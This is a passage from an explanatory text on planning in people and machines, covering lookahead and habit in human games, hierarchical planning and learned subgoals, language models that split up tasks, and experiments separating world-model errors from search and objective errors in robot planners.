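People can also look only a few steps ahead and rely on experience for the rest. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a touchscreen game in which players traced a path through a scrolling lattice of discs, earning more for larger discs. The players' paths were consistent with planning several steps ahead. When the game became too demanding, players tended to look less far ahead or update their plans less often, rather than make rougher calculations.

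The usual evidence for habit comes from the *two-step task*. A player picks one of two symbols, each of which usually leads to its own second screen but occasionally to the other one. The player then makes a second choice, which may win money, with odds that change slowly. Suppose the player picks the left symbol, lands on the right symbol's screen, and wins. A player who repeats whatever paid off will pick the left symbol again, while a player who plans will switch to the right symbol because it is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. People's choices show a mix of both strategies.

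This mixture may have other explanations. Some researchers argue that what looks like planning in the task could come from a more sophisticated kind of habit. Others argue that what looks like habit could be planning by people who have misunderstood the rules.

The *plan-until-habit* model combines the two within a single decision:

value of a plan = rewards over the first d steps + habitual value of the state reached

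Here d is the number of steps the person thinks through. The last term does the same job as the value function that lets a program stop at its horizon. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a version that also chooses which branches to extend, favouring those where more thought is most likely to help. In simulations, models of this kind reproduce several results from the game with six boxes, including shallower planning under time pressure and a gradual shift to habit with practice. But habitual values come from past experience, so they can mislead when circumstances change, just as the van's fixed policy can when a road floods.

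### Experts and first-time players

Experience can also let people search further ahead. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search in full.

Planning depth can't be observed directly, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it from players' moves. As Kuperwajs and colleagues explain, they fitted a model that scores a position by its patterns, such as three pieces in a line, and then searches the most promising continuations first. It sometimes overlooks a pattern at random, as a distracted person might. In the fitted models, stronger players searched deeper and overlooked fewer patterns, so their greater skill came from better evaluation as well as deeper search.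 These depth estimates are reliable only to the extent that the model describes players' thinking accurately.

People playing a game for the first time seem to look ahead much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. In one experiment, 302 people played each other at 40 of these games and at ordinary noughts and crosses, each playing any game only once. The researchers compared their 9,892 moves with three models. The first looked one step ahead and scored each move by how much it advanced the player's goal and blocked the opponent. The second searched about five steps ahead with a more sophisticated evaluation, and the third moved at random.

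The one-step model matched beginners' play best overall and in 37 of the 41 games. It did less well in some unusual games, such as those in which completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves remained, versions that looked further ahead did about as well. The deeper model also evaluated positions differently, so its poorer overall match isn't enough to show that beginners look only one step ahead.

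Such limited lookahead can still support sensible judgements. Another 238 people read the rules and estimated who would win, without playing. Their estimates closely matched those of a model that simulates about six quick games between players who look one step ahead. This model was roughly 700 times faster than the one that searches deeper, and its estimates still tracked the results of perfect play reasonably well.

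### When further thought is worth the cost

*Resource rationality* is an attempt to explain these shortcuts with a single principle, that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Applied to planning, it means that a person should think further only while

E[max Q_after] − max Q_now > c

Q_now is the current estimate of an option's value, and Q_after is the estimate after more thought. max gives the value of the best option, E[…] is the average over the possible results of the extra thought, and c is the penalty for thinking.

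Suppose the courier firm's owner must choose between two contracts. Contract A will earn $500. Contract B will earn either $300 or $600, with equal probability, and an hour with the figures would show which. Without that hour she should take A, because B is worth only $450 on average. With it, she would take B half the time and A otherwise, for an average of

0.5 × $600 + 0.5 × $500 = $550

The hour is therefore worth $50, so she should spend it if her time costs $30 an hour but not if it costs $60. Uncertainty justifies more thought only if the answer could change the decision. If B could earn only $420 or $480, she would choose A either way, so the hour would be worth nothing.

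Online chess offers some support for this account. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the program Stockfish to estimate how much deeper calculation would improve the choice of move in positions from Lichess games. They found that players thought for longer where calculation helped more, and that the effect was larger among stronger players.

The inequality is hard to apply because working out the expected gain also takes thought. The owner would have to know the odds on contract B before deciding whether to study it. People may instead use rough estimates from experience, as in the plan-until-habit model.

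The pruning experiment is harder to reconcile with this account, because people went on pruning when it cost them money. Stopping at large losses may still be a sensible habit if it takes little effort and works well in most of life, even though it fails in one unusual game. Supporting that claim would take evidence about how often large losses in everyday life lead to larger gains, because without it almost any mistake could be explained as a rational way to save effort.

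### How options come to mind

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about how people decide what to consider, because the participants knew the rules and had a limited set of actions to choose from. The game with six boxes had two buttons, the mazes allowed a few directions of movement, and four-in-a-row has at most 36 legal moves. The courier firm's owner, by contrast, has to think of her options herself.

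In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players scenes from a match and asked what the player with the ball could do. The first options that came to mind were generally better than later ones, so a player lost little by stopping early.

Adam Morris and colleagues studied where such options come from in nine experiments with nearly 4,000 people, reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021). Actions that had succeeded in the past came to mind readily, even when that success was irrelevant to the current problem. People then compared the few candidates more carefully, based on what mattered in the situation at hand.

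People can deal with a huge action space efficiently by thinking carefully about only a handful of plausible actions. This has the same weakness as a tree search that draws its moves from a learned policy, because the candidates may not include an action that has never worked before or that nobody has tried.

### Late theses and better strategies

People's plans can also be badly wrong. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. Their estimates of how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it could averaged 49 days, which was still too short.

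This tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take is called the *planning fallacy*. In further studies, Buehler and colleagues found that people mostly imagined how the work would go and paid little attention to how long similar jobs had taken them before. A simplified mental picture may contribute to the error. Someone deciding which chapter to write first can easily leave out illness and broken printers, because they delay every order of work equally, but a forecast that leaves them out gives too early a finishing date.

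Practice with feedback can improve some kinds of planning. *Leveraging AI to improve human planning in large partially observable environments* (2023) describes an algorithm that searches for strategies people could use when part of the situation is hidden, taking into account the effort of thinking. A tutoring program then taught people the resulting strategy by giving feedback on their planning as the problems got harder. In an experiment with 330 participants, people's own strategies were far from the best available, and the training improved them substantially. The exercises were artificial, so the result doesn't show that the training would help with real tasks, such as finishing a thesis on time.

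## Subgoals, skills and hierarchical planning in machines

A traveller who chooses which regions to cross before choosing streets plans at two levels. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that machines need many more levels to act competently over days or years. In the getAbstract interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he points out that the Go program AlphaGo could think 60 or more moves ahead, whereas driving to work takes "tens of millions of motor control decisions".

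In the slides for his conference talk *Life*, Russell (2012) counts the commands a person sends to their muscles, assuming ten commands a second for each of about 640 muscles. That makes 6,400 commands a second, or about 23 million in an hour's drive and 20 trillion in a life of 100 years. He puts a trip to a conference at 3 billion.

These figures overstate the number of real decisions, since many muscles are idle or move together. But even if only one command in a thousand were a real choice, an hour's drive would involve 23,000 choices, and no search could look that far ahead one choice at a time. According to Russell, people cope by thinking at dozens of levels, from small movements of the steering wheel to a week-long project to a career. They plan the near future in detail and leave the distant future abstract. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) still listed decision-making over long timescales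 among the breakthroughs AI needed.

### How much a few subgoals save

A 12-step plan with ten choices at each step has 10^12 possible sequences, which would take a computer more than 11 days to check at a million a second. Now suppose somebody supplies three correct subgoals, which the plan should reach after three, six and nine steps. The planner can solve each of the four parts separately, so it has to check only

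4 × 10^3 = 4,000

sequences, which takes 0.004 seconds. In general, cutting a plan of L steps into parts of k steps reduces the number of sequences from b^L to (L / k) × b^k, where b is the branching factor.

This calculation leaves out the cost of finding the subgoals. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, include it. Their planner first solves a version of the problem that ignores most details. It then fills the gaps between the steps of that rough plan with more detailed steps, fills the gaps between those, and continues until it reaches actions it can perform. If every gap takes k steps to fill, the total work is about

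b^k × (L − 1) / (k − 1)

For ten choices at every level and gaps of three steps, this gives:

| Steps in the final plan | Sequences without a hierarchy | Sequences with a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10^9 | 4,000 |
| 27 | 10^27 | 13,000 |
| 81 | 10^81 | 40,000 |

The work in the middle column grows exponentially with the length of the plan, while the work in the last column grows only in proportion to it. According to Montgomery and Durfee's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (1993), Richard Korf derived this result in 1987 and Craig Knoblock in 1991. Knoblock's paper, *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, also gives assumptions that are sufficient for this reduction, but real problems often violate them.

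### When the parts don't fit together

The most important assumption is the *downward refinement property*. A hierarchy has this property if, whenever a problem has a solution, the planner can turn every abstract plan for it into a detailed one. Suppose the van from Ashby can hold only two parcels, but the abstract version of the problem ignores its capacity. The abstract plan might be to load all three parcels and drive round the ring. No detailed plan matches it, so the planner has to go back and find another abstract plan.

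Bacchus and Yang found in experiments with two planning programs that hierarchies helped only when most abstract plans could be worked out in detail, and otherwise sometimes slowed planning. To explain this, they calculated the expected work when each abstract plan has a probability p of surviving the next round of detail. Planning is fast when p is close to 1, and also when p is close to 0, because bad plans then fail at once. It is slowest when p is in the middle, because a bad plan may survive several rounds before it fails.

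The saving also shrinks if the parts interfere with each other. The planner has to solve r interacting parts together, which takes about b^(r × k) sequences. For the 12-step plan, two interacting parts take a million sequences instead of 2,000, and all four take 10^12, as many as planning without subgoals.

Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube has to disturb parts it has already solved. He therefore had a program learn *macro-operators*, fixed sequences of moves that put another piece in place and restore the earlier ones by the end. The planner can then treat each sequence as a single action.

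Even a hierarchy with the downward refinement property can lead a planner to a far longer plan than necessary. In *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, Bäckström and Jonsson (1995) constructed a family of puzzles that each have two possible hierarchies, which differ only in the order in which the planner considers certain facts. For a puzzle with 40 facts, one hierarchy leads to a plan of 40 actions and the other to a plan of more than two million.

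The longer plan arises because two of the abstract steps seem to work equally well in either order. In the wrong order, the planner has to make a set of lower-level facts true for one step and then false again for the other. The same thing happens at each level below, so the work doubles each time. Bäckström and Jonsson showed that two programs for building hierarchies automatically couldn't distinguish the good order from the bad one. An ordinary planner with a standard heuristic solves these puzzles quickly, so having no hierarchy would have been better here.

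### Recipes written by hand

The oldest way to get a good hierarchy is to have an expert write one. A *hierarchical task network* is a collection of recipes, each breaking a task into smaller tasks. In Russell's example, a traveller can begin a journey by going to either San Francisco or Oakland airport, and one way to reach San Francisco airport is to walk to the station and take the train. The planner starts with the whole task, replaces it with the smaller tasks from one recipe, and repeats this for each smaller task until only basic actions remain. If it reaches an impossible action, it goes back and tries another recipe.

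The expert's recipes reduce how much a planner of this kind has to search, but it can find only the plans they allow. Suppose the courier firm's only recipe for delivering a parcel is to load it at Ashby, drive to its town and unload it. For three parcels, the best plan the planner can build from this recipe takes 13 actions, because the van returns to Ashby after each of the first two deliveries. The planner cannot find the nine-action plan, in which the van loads all three parcels before it leaves.

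The planner also needs a description of what a high-level task can achieve before it works out the details. Russell and the computer scientists Bhaskara Marthi and Jason Wolfe proposed describing each task by the set of states that at least one of its recipes can reach. This set is often too complicated to write down exactly, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic one includes every state that the task might reach, and the pessimistic one includes only states that it can certainly reach. If a plan's pessimistic set contains the goal, the plan is sure to work and the planner can commit to it. If even the optimistic set doesn't contain the goal, the planner discards the plan. It has to work out the details only when the goal is in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one.

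In one test, a gripper had to rearrange blocks in a simulated warehouse, where it could turn round only in the top row. If the whole top row was free, the pessimistic description of "navigate" guaranteed that the gripper could reach any free square. Otherwise it guaranteed nothing. One puzzle required a 90-step plan. Planners without such descriptions, hierarchical or not, hadn't finished after 10,000 seconds.

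Downward refinement always holds if the descriptions are true, but Russell notes that the difficulty is then in writing true ones. This is feasible for a gripper in a grid, but the owner of the courier firm could hardly write a true description of "win back the angry customer", because nobody can list the conditions under which it is certain to work.

### Options and partly written programs

Another approach treats a skill as a single action. In reinforcement learning, an *option* has three parts: an initiation set of states where the skill can start; a policy that determines the basic actions while the skill is running; and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For the van, the option "go to Corley" could start in any town. Its policy would be to drive to the next town round the ring, and it would stop at Corley or at a closed road.

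A planner values an option by adding up the rewards along the way and the value of the state where it ends:

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γ × r₂ + … + γ^(k−1) × r_k + γ^k × V(s_k)]

Here o is the option, k is the number of steps it takes, r₁ to r_k are the rewards, s_k is the final state and V is its estimated value. The discount factor γ is the same as before. The number of steps can vary, so the planner can compare a two-hour drive with a two-minute phone call.

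Options shorten a plan but also add to the choices at each step. Suppose we add ten options to the van's five basic actions, giving it 15 choices. If the options cut a nine-step plan to three steps, the number of possible sequences falls from about 2 million to 3,375. If they cut it only to six steps, the number rises to about 11 million. The planner therefore does better without the options unless they fit the task well.

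People can also write part of a program and let a machine learn the rest. Russell's slides describe a game in which peasants gather wood and gold. With 15 peasants and seven actions each, there are 7^15, or about 4.7 trillion, possible combinations at every step. The programmer specifies that gathering wood means choosing a forest, walking there, taking the wood, walking back and dropping it off. The system learns from experience which forest to choose and which way to walk.

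This structure makes learning easier because a peasant on the way to a forest can ignore how much gold is stored. But if all the peasants share one reward, an idle peasant appears to have done well whenever another brings back gold. Russell describes learning in this situation as hopelessly slow when there are many peasants. His team fixed this problem by dividing the reward among the peasants.

### Subgoals that a machine learns for itself

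Recipes, options and partial programs all raise the question of where the high-level actions come from. Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, describes a partial answer. His team's robot had to reach a point about 100 metres away in a building it had never seen. Each of its abstract actions was to go to an edge of the known area and explore beyond it. The robot learned to estimate whether each edge led to the goal, and it searched over these few actions instead of individual movements. It learned to avoid most offices, which are usually dead ends, and reached the goal much faster in simulation. But people had designed the actions for this one task, and Stein notes that these actions would be useless for washing dishes.

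*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, a system that learns its own subgoals. Director trains two policies inside a learned world model. The upper policy picks a latent state as the goal and is rewarded for progress on the task and for exploring. The lower policy is rewarded for reaching that goal. The world model can also turn the goals into images, so people can see what the system is aiming for. Director learned to guide a four-legged robot through a 3D maze using the robot's own camera and body sensors, whereas earlier systems had also received the robot's position or a view from above.

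LeCun has proposed a more general design that stacks several *joint-embedding predictive architectures* (JEPAs), which, like V-JEPA 2, predict a numerical summary of the future. The lowest predicts the near future in detail, and each one above it predicts further ahead in less detail. A planner would first choose a rough course at the top level, and each predicted state would become a subgoal for the level below.

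*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests parts of this proposal in a system with two world models. The lower one predicts the effects of individual movements. The upper one predicts further ahead, using *macro-actions* that each summarise a series of movements. For the robot arm, a macro-action is a list of four numbers. The upper planner uses the cross-entropy method to find macro-actions that should lead to the goal. The lower planner then looks for movements that lead to the first state the upper model predicts on the way there. After each step, both levels plan again.

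The table compares this system with planners that use only the lower level. The first three rows are from a real robot arm and the rest from simulations.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and move a cup | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and move a box | 0% | 60% |
| Open or close a drawer | 30% | 70% |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
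| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Maze, goal 5 to 8 squares away | 100% | 100% |
| Maze, goal 9 to 12 squares away | 84% | 95% |
| Maze, goal 13 to 16 squares away | 44% | 83% |

The benefit grows with distance, as the theory predicts. The cup and the box are difficult for a different reason. To move a cup, the arm often has to make the scene less like the goal photograph first, and a planner that looks only a little way ahead avoids such movements. People gave the original V-JEPA 2 robot intermediate photographs for these tasks, but here the upper model produced the subgoals.

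These comparisons are fairly clean. On the robot, the one-level planner had the same design and training data as the lower half of the hierarchical one. In Push-T, larger one-level models still did worse than the hierarchical planner. The robot results are less precise than the number of attempts suggests, because each object had ten arrangements with five attempts at each, and attempts at the same arrangement usually had the same result. A score of 70% is closer to seven successes out of ten than to 35 out of 50. Many of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth, possibly because the coarse subgoals had lost details that the lower planner needed.

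### Which details a learned hierarchy drops

In that system, both levels describe a state with the same list of numbers, so the upper level looks further ahead but its description of the state is no simpler. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, gave each level its own description. They trained all the levels together, and each level's steps covered twice as much time as those of the level below.

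One of their tests was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The researchers checked how much information about the robot they could recover from each level. They could recover its location at every level, but its leg positions became harder to recover at higher levels. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses a room, so nobody can predict their positions far in advance. Training rewards each level for accurate predictions, which encourages the upper levels to drop whatever they can't predict.

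A planner with one level succeeded in 18% of AntMaze trials. Success rose to 39% with two levels and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four, although the margin of error is wide enough that this drop may be due to chance. A one-level planner that used the top level of the three-level system to measure its distance from the goal succeeded only 22% of the time. When all three levels shared one description, the success rate was little more than half that with separate descriptions. Most of the improvement therefore required both shorter searches and simpler descriptions.

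Adding levels didn't always help. In Push-T, a two-level system did at least as well as the one-level planner, but three levels did poorly. Zhang and colleagues suspect there was too little training data, because the upper levels need long recordings and the Push-T recordings are short. The three-level system could use only 58% of the data available to the one-level planner, and the four-level system could use only 14%.

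The upper levels also learned little abstraction in tasks that involved handling objects. Zhang and colleagues found that levels drop details only if some parts of the scene change much faster than others. When the fastest part changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, the upper levels kept nearly everything. This is a serious limitation because the speed of a change is a poor guide to its importance. A cup can slip out of a gripper in a fraction of a second and ruin the task, while the weather outside the window changes slowly and has no effect on it.

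*FF-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that learns subgoals from recordings of successful demonstrations. It predicts the next few subgoals directly, so it needs neither a photograph of the final goal nor a search over the whole task. But it doesn't account for the actions needed to get from one subgoal to the next, so it relies on the demonstrations for subgoals that are reachable from one another. People still supply much of the abstraction, because they decide what to demonstrate and what counts as success.

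### Language models that split up tasks

Language models can draw on far more human abstractions. When asked how to clean up a spilled drink, a model can list the steps of finding a sponge, bringing it over and wiping the table, because people have written down many such instructions. Language models have arguably learned from text the hierarchy that earlier researchers had to write by hand.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), by Michael Ahn and colleagues, describes SayCan, a Google robot system that used a language model to help choose its next step. The model rated how useful each skill on a fixed list would be, and a value function estimated whether the robot could perform it from its current position. The robot then performed the skill with the highest combined score. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, it chose a correct sequence for 84% and completed 74%. The language model supplied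 only the order of the steps, since people had chosen the skills and the robot had learned its movements separately.

A language model can also write its own skills as code. In *Voyager* (2023), Guanzhi Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing short programs. When a program worked, the system saved it with a description so that later programs could use it. GPT-4 also chose which task to try next. When the researchers had tasks chosen at random instead, the system found 93% fewer distinct items.

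*Voyager* shows how useful this kind of knowledge can be, but GPT-4 was probably trained on a lot of text about Minecraft. Unlike Dreamer 4, which used a mouse and keyboard, GPT-4 controlled the game through ready-made commands, so a person had already solved the lowest level of the problem.

Splitting a task into very small steps can prevent errors from building up. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used language models to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves. A model that makes an average of one mistake in every 1,000 moves has only a 37% chance of getting through the first 1,000 without one. The researchers therefore split the task into single moves and chose each one by a vote among several separate model calls, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. But the instructions included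 the strategy for choosing each move, so the experiment didn't test whether models can find a decomposition themselves.

Splitting up a task can also make performance worse. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups that shared the work, using the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can work on several parts at once, a group with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task about crafting items in Minecraft, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower. Each crafting step changes which materials are left for the next, so the subtasks probably interfered with each other in the way Bacchus and Yang warned about. Agents in a group also have to use part of their computing budget to communicate.

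An outline from a language model is an abstract plan, and it may not have the downward refinement property either. Suppose the courier firm's owner asks for a plan to expand, and the model produces six sensible steps, including a bank loan and a second van. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being feasible for her firm, the whole plan has only a 53% chance. The model was trained on text about many small firms, but it has no information about whether her bank will approve the loan.

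### New domains and physical control

The best language models can apparently find useful ways to describe a small, closed world that looks unfamiliar. When researchers scrambled the names in puzzles, GPT-4.1 failed, as we would expect of a model that can only repeat ways of dividing a task that it has read about. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only slightly worse with scrambled names, and GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Neither test shows whether the models find these descriptions by setting subgoals.

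The case for inherited abstractions is weaker for physical control. Zidan and colleagues argue that language models lack a grounded understanding of the physical world because they work mainly with text. They link this to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that chess and similar mental tasks are easier for machines than the movements animals make without effort. They also claim that such models struggle with long plans. That claim is out of date for formal puzzles, but experiments give some support to their point about movement.

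The study with the cup and the box also tested *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and written instructions and output a robot's movements. The best of them, π0.5-DROID, moved the cup in 68% of trials, about as often as the two-level planner, but moved the box in only 36%, compared with the planner's 60%. The planner had learned from roughly 130 hours of robot recordings, about 1/77 as much data as π0.5-DROID. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the planner received a photograph of the goal and π0.5-DROID a written instruction. But the instructions for the cup and the box are equally easy to write, so familiarity with the words doesn't explain why π0.5-DROID did worse with the box. Text contains plenty of instructions for picking things up but very little about where to place the fingers or how hard to grip, which robots have to learn from physical experience.

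## Experiments that separate planner failures from model failures

When a robot fails to move a cup, researchers tend to blame a weak causal model, weak search or missing abstraction. A weak causal model mispredicts what the robot's actions will do. With weak search, the planner never tries a sequence that would have worked. Without abstraction, it looks for a long series of small movements when it needs a few subgoals or skills. Replacing the model with a perfect one should remove most failures if prediction is at fault, but hardly any if search is. Several studies from 2026 tested these explanations by replacing one part of a planning system and keeping the rest. Their results suggest that the planning objective may also be at fault.

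### A limit on what a bad plan can cost

Let J(p) be the true value of a plan p, and Ĵ(p) the value that the planner computes for it with its own model and objective. The best plan is p\*, and the planner picks p̂. The loss is J(p\*) − J(p̂), and it stays the same if we add and subtract the two computed values:

J(p\*) − J(p̂) = [J(p\*) − Ĵ(p\*)] + [Ĵ(p\*) − Ĵ(p̂)] + [Ĵ(p̂) − J(p̂)]

The outer brackets are the planner's errors about the value of each plan. If it never misjudges a plan by more than ε, they add up to at most 2ε. The middle bracket shows how much higher the planner would have rated the best plan than the one it picked. If the search always finds a plan rated within δ of the highest rating available, this bracket is at most δ. Therefore

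loss ≤ 2ε + δ

Suppose the courier firm can use a northern route worth $200 or a southern one worth $170. Its planner underrates the northern route by $20 and overrates the southern one by $20, so it values them at $180 and $190. The planner considers both routes, so δ is zero, but it picks the southern one and the firm loses $30. When δ is zero, errors of up to $20 per route can lose the firm at most $40, because the planner can underrate the best route and overrate a worse one. If it had overrated both routes by $20, the firm would have lost nothing.

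The error ε can come from a wrong prediction or from an objective that assigns the wrong value to a correct one. The formula compares p̂ only with plans the planner could have expressed, so it omits the loss from a missing option, such as asking the neighbour to take the parcel. A better abstraction can add such options or reduce δ by making good plans easier to find.

### Why blame doesn't divide into shares

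The two errors in the formula affect each other, so it doesn't cleanly divide the loss between the model and the search. A wider search reduces δ, but it can also lead the planner to a plan with a larger model error, as in model exploitation.

Gains in success rate can't always be divided between the planner and the model either. Suppose the van's model shows a flooded road as open, and its planner also stops searching one action short of a complete plan. If researchers fix only the model or only extend the search, the van delivers no parcels. If they do both, it delivers all three, so whichever repair comes second seems to deserve all the credit. Replacing one part measures the effect of that repair given the state of the other parts. To see how two repairs interact, researchers have to test each one alone and both together.

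### Short rollouts and distant targets

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied sixteen tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm exercises such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. An expert program finishes each task in 16 to 53 control steps of two robot actions each. The planner looked only five control steps ahead and scored each candidate action sequence by how close any of the predicted states came to a target image.

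To measure how far ahead such scores are useful, the researchers compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random sequences as they moved the target further away. They defined the *plannable range* as the greatest distance tested at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. It was ten steps for a world model built on the V-JEPA 2.1 image encoder, and between five and ten steps for the five encoders they tried.

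Alrasheed and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but had the same range. Training the predictor on five-step rollouts instead of single steps extended the range from five to ten steps, but training on twenty-step rollouts did not extend it further. The range grew beyond ten only with longer rollouts during planning. With twenty-step planning rollouts, the expert's actions beat every random sequence on the four tasks tested, even for targets twenty steps away.

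One test replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was exact, and scored candidate plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from the target. The rollout was still five steps long. When the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty, success fell from 92% to 41% with the simulator and from 76% to 40% with the learned model. Using the simulator therefore raised success by 16 points for the near target but only one point for the distant one. Exact prediction may not account for all of that gain, because the runs with the learned model scored plans by the distance between image summaries instead of true positions.

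Distance to the target is a poor measure of progress when the target is far away. The gripper has to make detours, and good and bad candidates all end up at nearly the same distance from a target that lies far beyond the rollout. In a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps away, about three-quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. The formula's ε can therefore be large even when every prediction is exact. More search doesn't help with this kind of error. On three tasks that the planner had failed, ten times as many candidates produced no successes in 60 attempts.

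### Longer rollouts, fresh observations and subgoals

The same study also let the learned model control the arm until the task was complete. In most of these tests the target was an image of the finished task:

| How the robot planned | Rollout | Success |
|---|---|---|
| From the first image only | 5 steps | 23% |
| From the first image only, six times the computation | 30 steps | 36% |
| Replanned from a new image after every step | 5 steps | 30% |
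| Replanned, same computation | 30 steps | 47% |
| Replanned, six times the computation | 30 steps | 52% |
| Replanned, with expert subgoals five steps ahead | 5 steps | 76% |

Replanning (model predictive control) added only 7 points with the short rollout but 16 with the long one. A new image corrects the planner's information about where the arm is, but a short rollout still can't show which movement leads to a distant goal. The planner reached 47% with long rollouts and used no extra computation, because it tried 17 candidates at a time instead of 100, so a few long rollouts were more useful here than many short ones.

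That advantage depended partly on a helpful goal image. When the image showed the task completed from a different starting arrangement of the objects, full thirty-step rollouts raised success only from 25% to 32%. Seven tasks improved and five got worse.

Expert subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's successful run of the same episode. The 76% therefore measures how well the model can plan when given subgoals from a route already known to work. The subgoals weren't enough without a trained predictor. In an earlier comparison on fewer tasks, a planner given such subgoals succeeded in 75.8% of episodes with a trained predictor and 0.8% with an untrained one.

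Eight of the tasks show why the order of repairs matters. Here the targets were always twenty steps ahead:

| Rollout | Learned model | Exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 16.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 steps, same computation | 29.4% | 46.3% |
| 20 steps, four times the computation | 36.9% | 55.0% |

Exact prediction seems to make the planner 13 points worse with the short rollout but 17 or 18 points better with the longer one. The two columns again measure distance differently, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a researcher who tested only the short rollout could wrongly conclude that better prediction is useless.

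Alrasheed and colleagues also had a trained robot policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used the world model, with expert subgoals, to choose among them. This raised the policy's success rate from 65% to 77% on the main tasks, but only from 2.5% to 6.2% on tasks with new objects or movements, because the model can't choose a good action sequence when all the proposals are poor.

### Exact predictions without a good candidate

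Poor proposals were also the main finding of the oracle-dynamics test by Gao and colleagues. One of their tasks was Two-Room, in which a dot has to pass through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. In the other, OGBench-Cube, a robot arm pushes a block. They replaced the learned predictor with the true environment but kept the encoder, the objective and the number of candidates. Each figure in the first two columns below comes from 600 episodes:

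| Task | Learned model | True environment | Learned model with guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| OGBench-Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

Exact prediction didn't improve results on one task and improved them moderately on the other. The researchers had logged the planner's candidates at two moments in each episode. In 86 of the 87 failures on Two-Room and 127 of the 139 on OGBench-Cube, no candidate at either moment would have reached the goal.

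The guided planner in the last column kept the imperfect model. It started its search from the actions in a similar recorded demonstration and also scored candidates by how closely they resembled demonstrated actions. Changing only the starting point raised success to 98.2% and 88.3%. But on a third task, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, the same change lowered success from 83.2% to 64.8%. The full system therefore checks whether its demonstrations look reliable before using them.

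Gao and colleagues also proved a theorem about planners with a limited number of candidates. Suppose a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and it succeeds only if it lies within a distance r of a hidden target, which is equally likely to be anywhere. The planner can test n candidates before choosing a plan, and each test reveals only success or failure. Its chance of finding a successful plan is at most

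(n + 1) × c_m × r^m

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With 9,000 candidates, r = 0.1 and ten numbers in the plan, this is about 2 in a million. With two numbers the formula gives more than 1, so it sets no limit at all. The model's accuracy appears nowhere in it, because the theorem already assumes that every test result is correct.

This is a worst case, since most objectives also show whether a failed candidate was close, and the cross-entropy method depends on that information to decide where to sample next. A misleading objective could therefore also explain the batches with no successful candidates, if it steered the search away from the goal before the batches were logged. When a logged batch contained any successful candidates, they made up about 93% to 95% of it, which suggests that the search had already narrowed by then. The lack of good candidates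 is therefore strong evidence that prediction was not the main problem in these two tasks, but weaker evidence that the objective was sound.

### Changing only the planning objective

Separate work on Two-Room does attribute failures to the objective. It concerns LeWorldModel, the world model that Gao and colleagues also used. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the model from its published description and tested it on goals 25 and 100 steps away. The rebuilt model reached 94% of the nearer goals but only 26% of the farther ones. The original developers' released model reached 84% and 14%.

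Models that predicted more accurately didn't consistently reach more of the distant goals. Among three models with known accuracy, the least accurate reached 80% of these goals, the middle one 14%, and the most accurate 26%. Success didn't fall consistently as accuracy rose, although Singh's *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) calls the relationship inverse.

The planner scored each imagined outcome by its squared distance from the goal in the model's latent space. To test this objective without planning, Singh compared latent distance with true distance for thousands of pairs of positions. Latent distance rose with true distance up to about 80 units, then levelled off, and beyond about 120 units it fell slightly. For a distant goal, moving away could therefore improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the dot ended farther from the goal than it started.

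The model encoded the information that the objective did not use. A simple linear formula recovered the dot's position from the latent state almost perfectly. The planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's prediction error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

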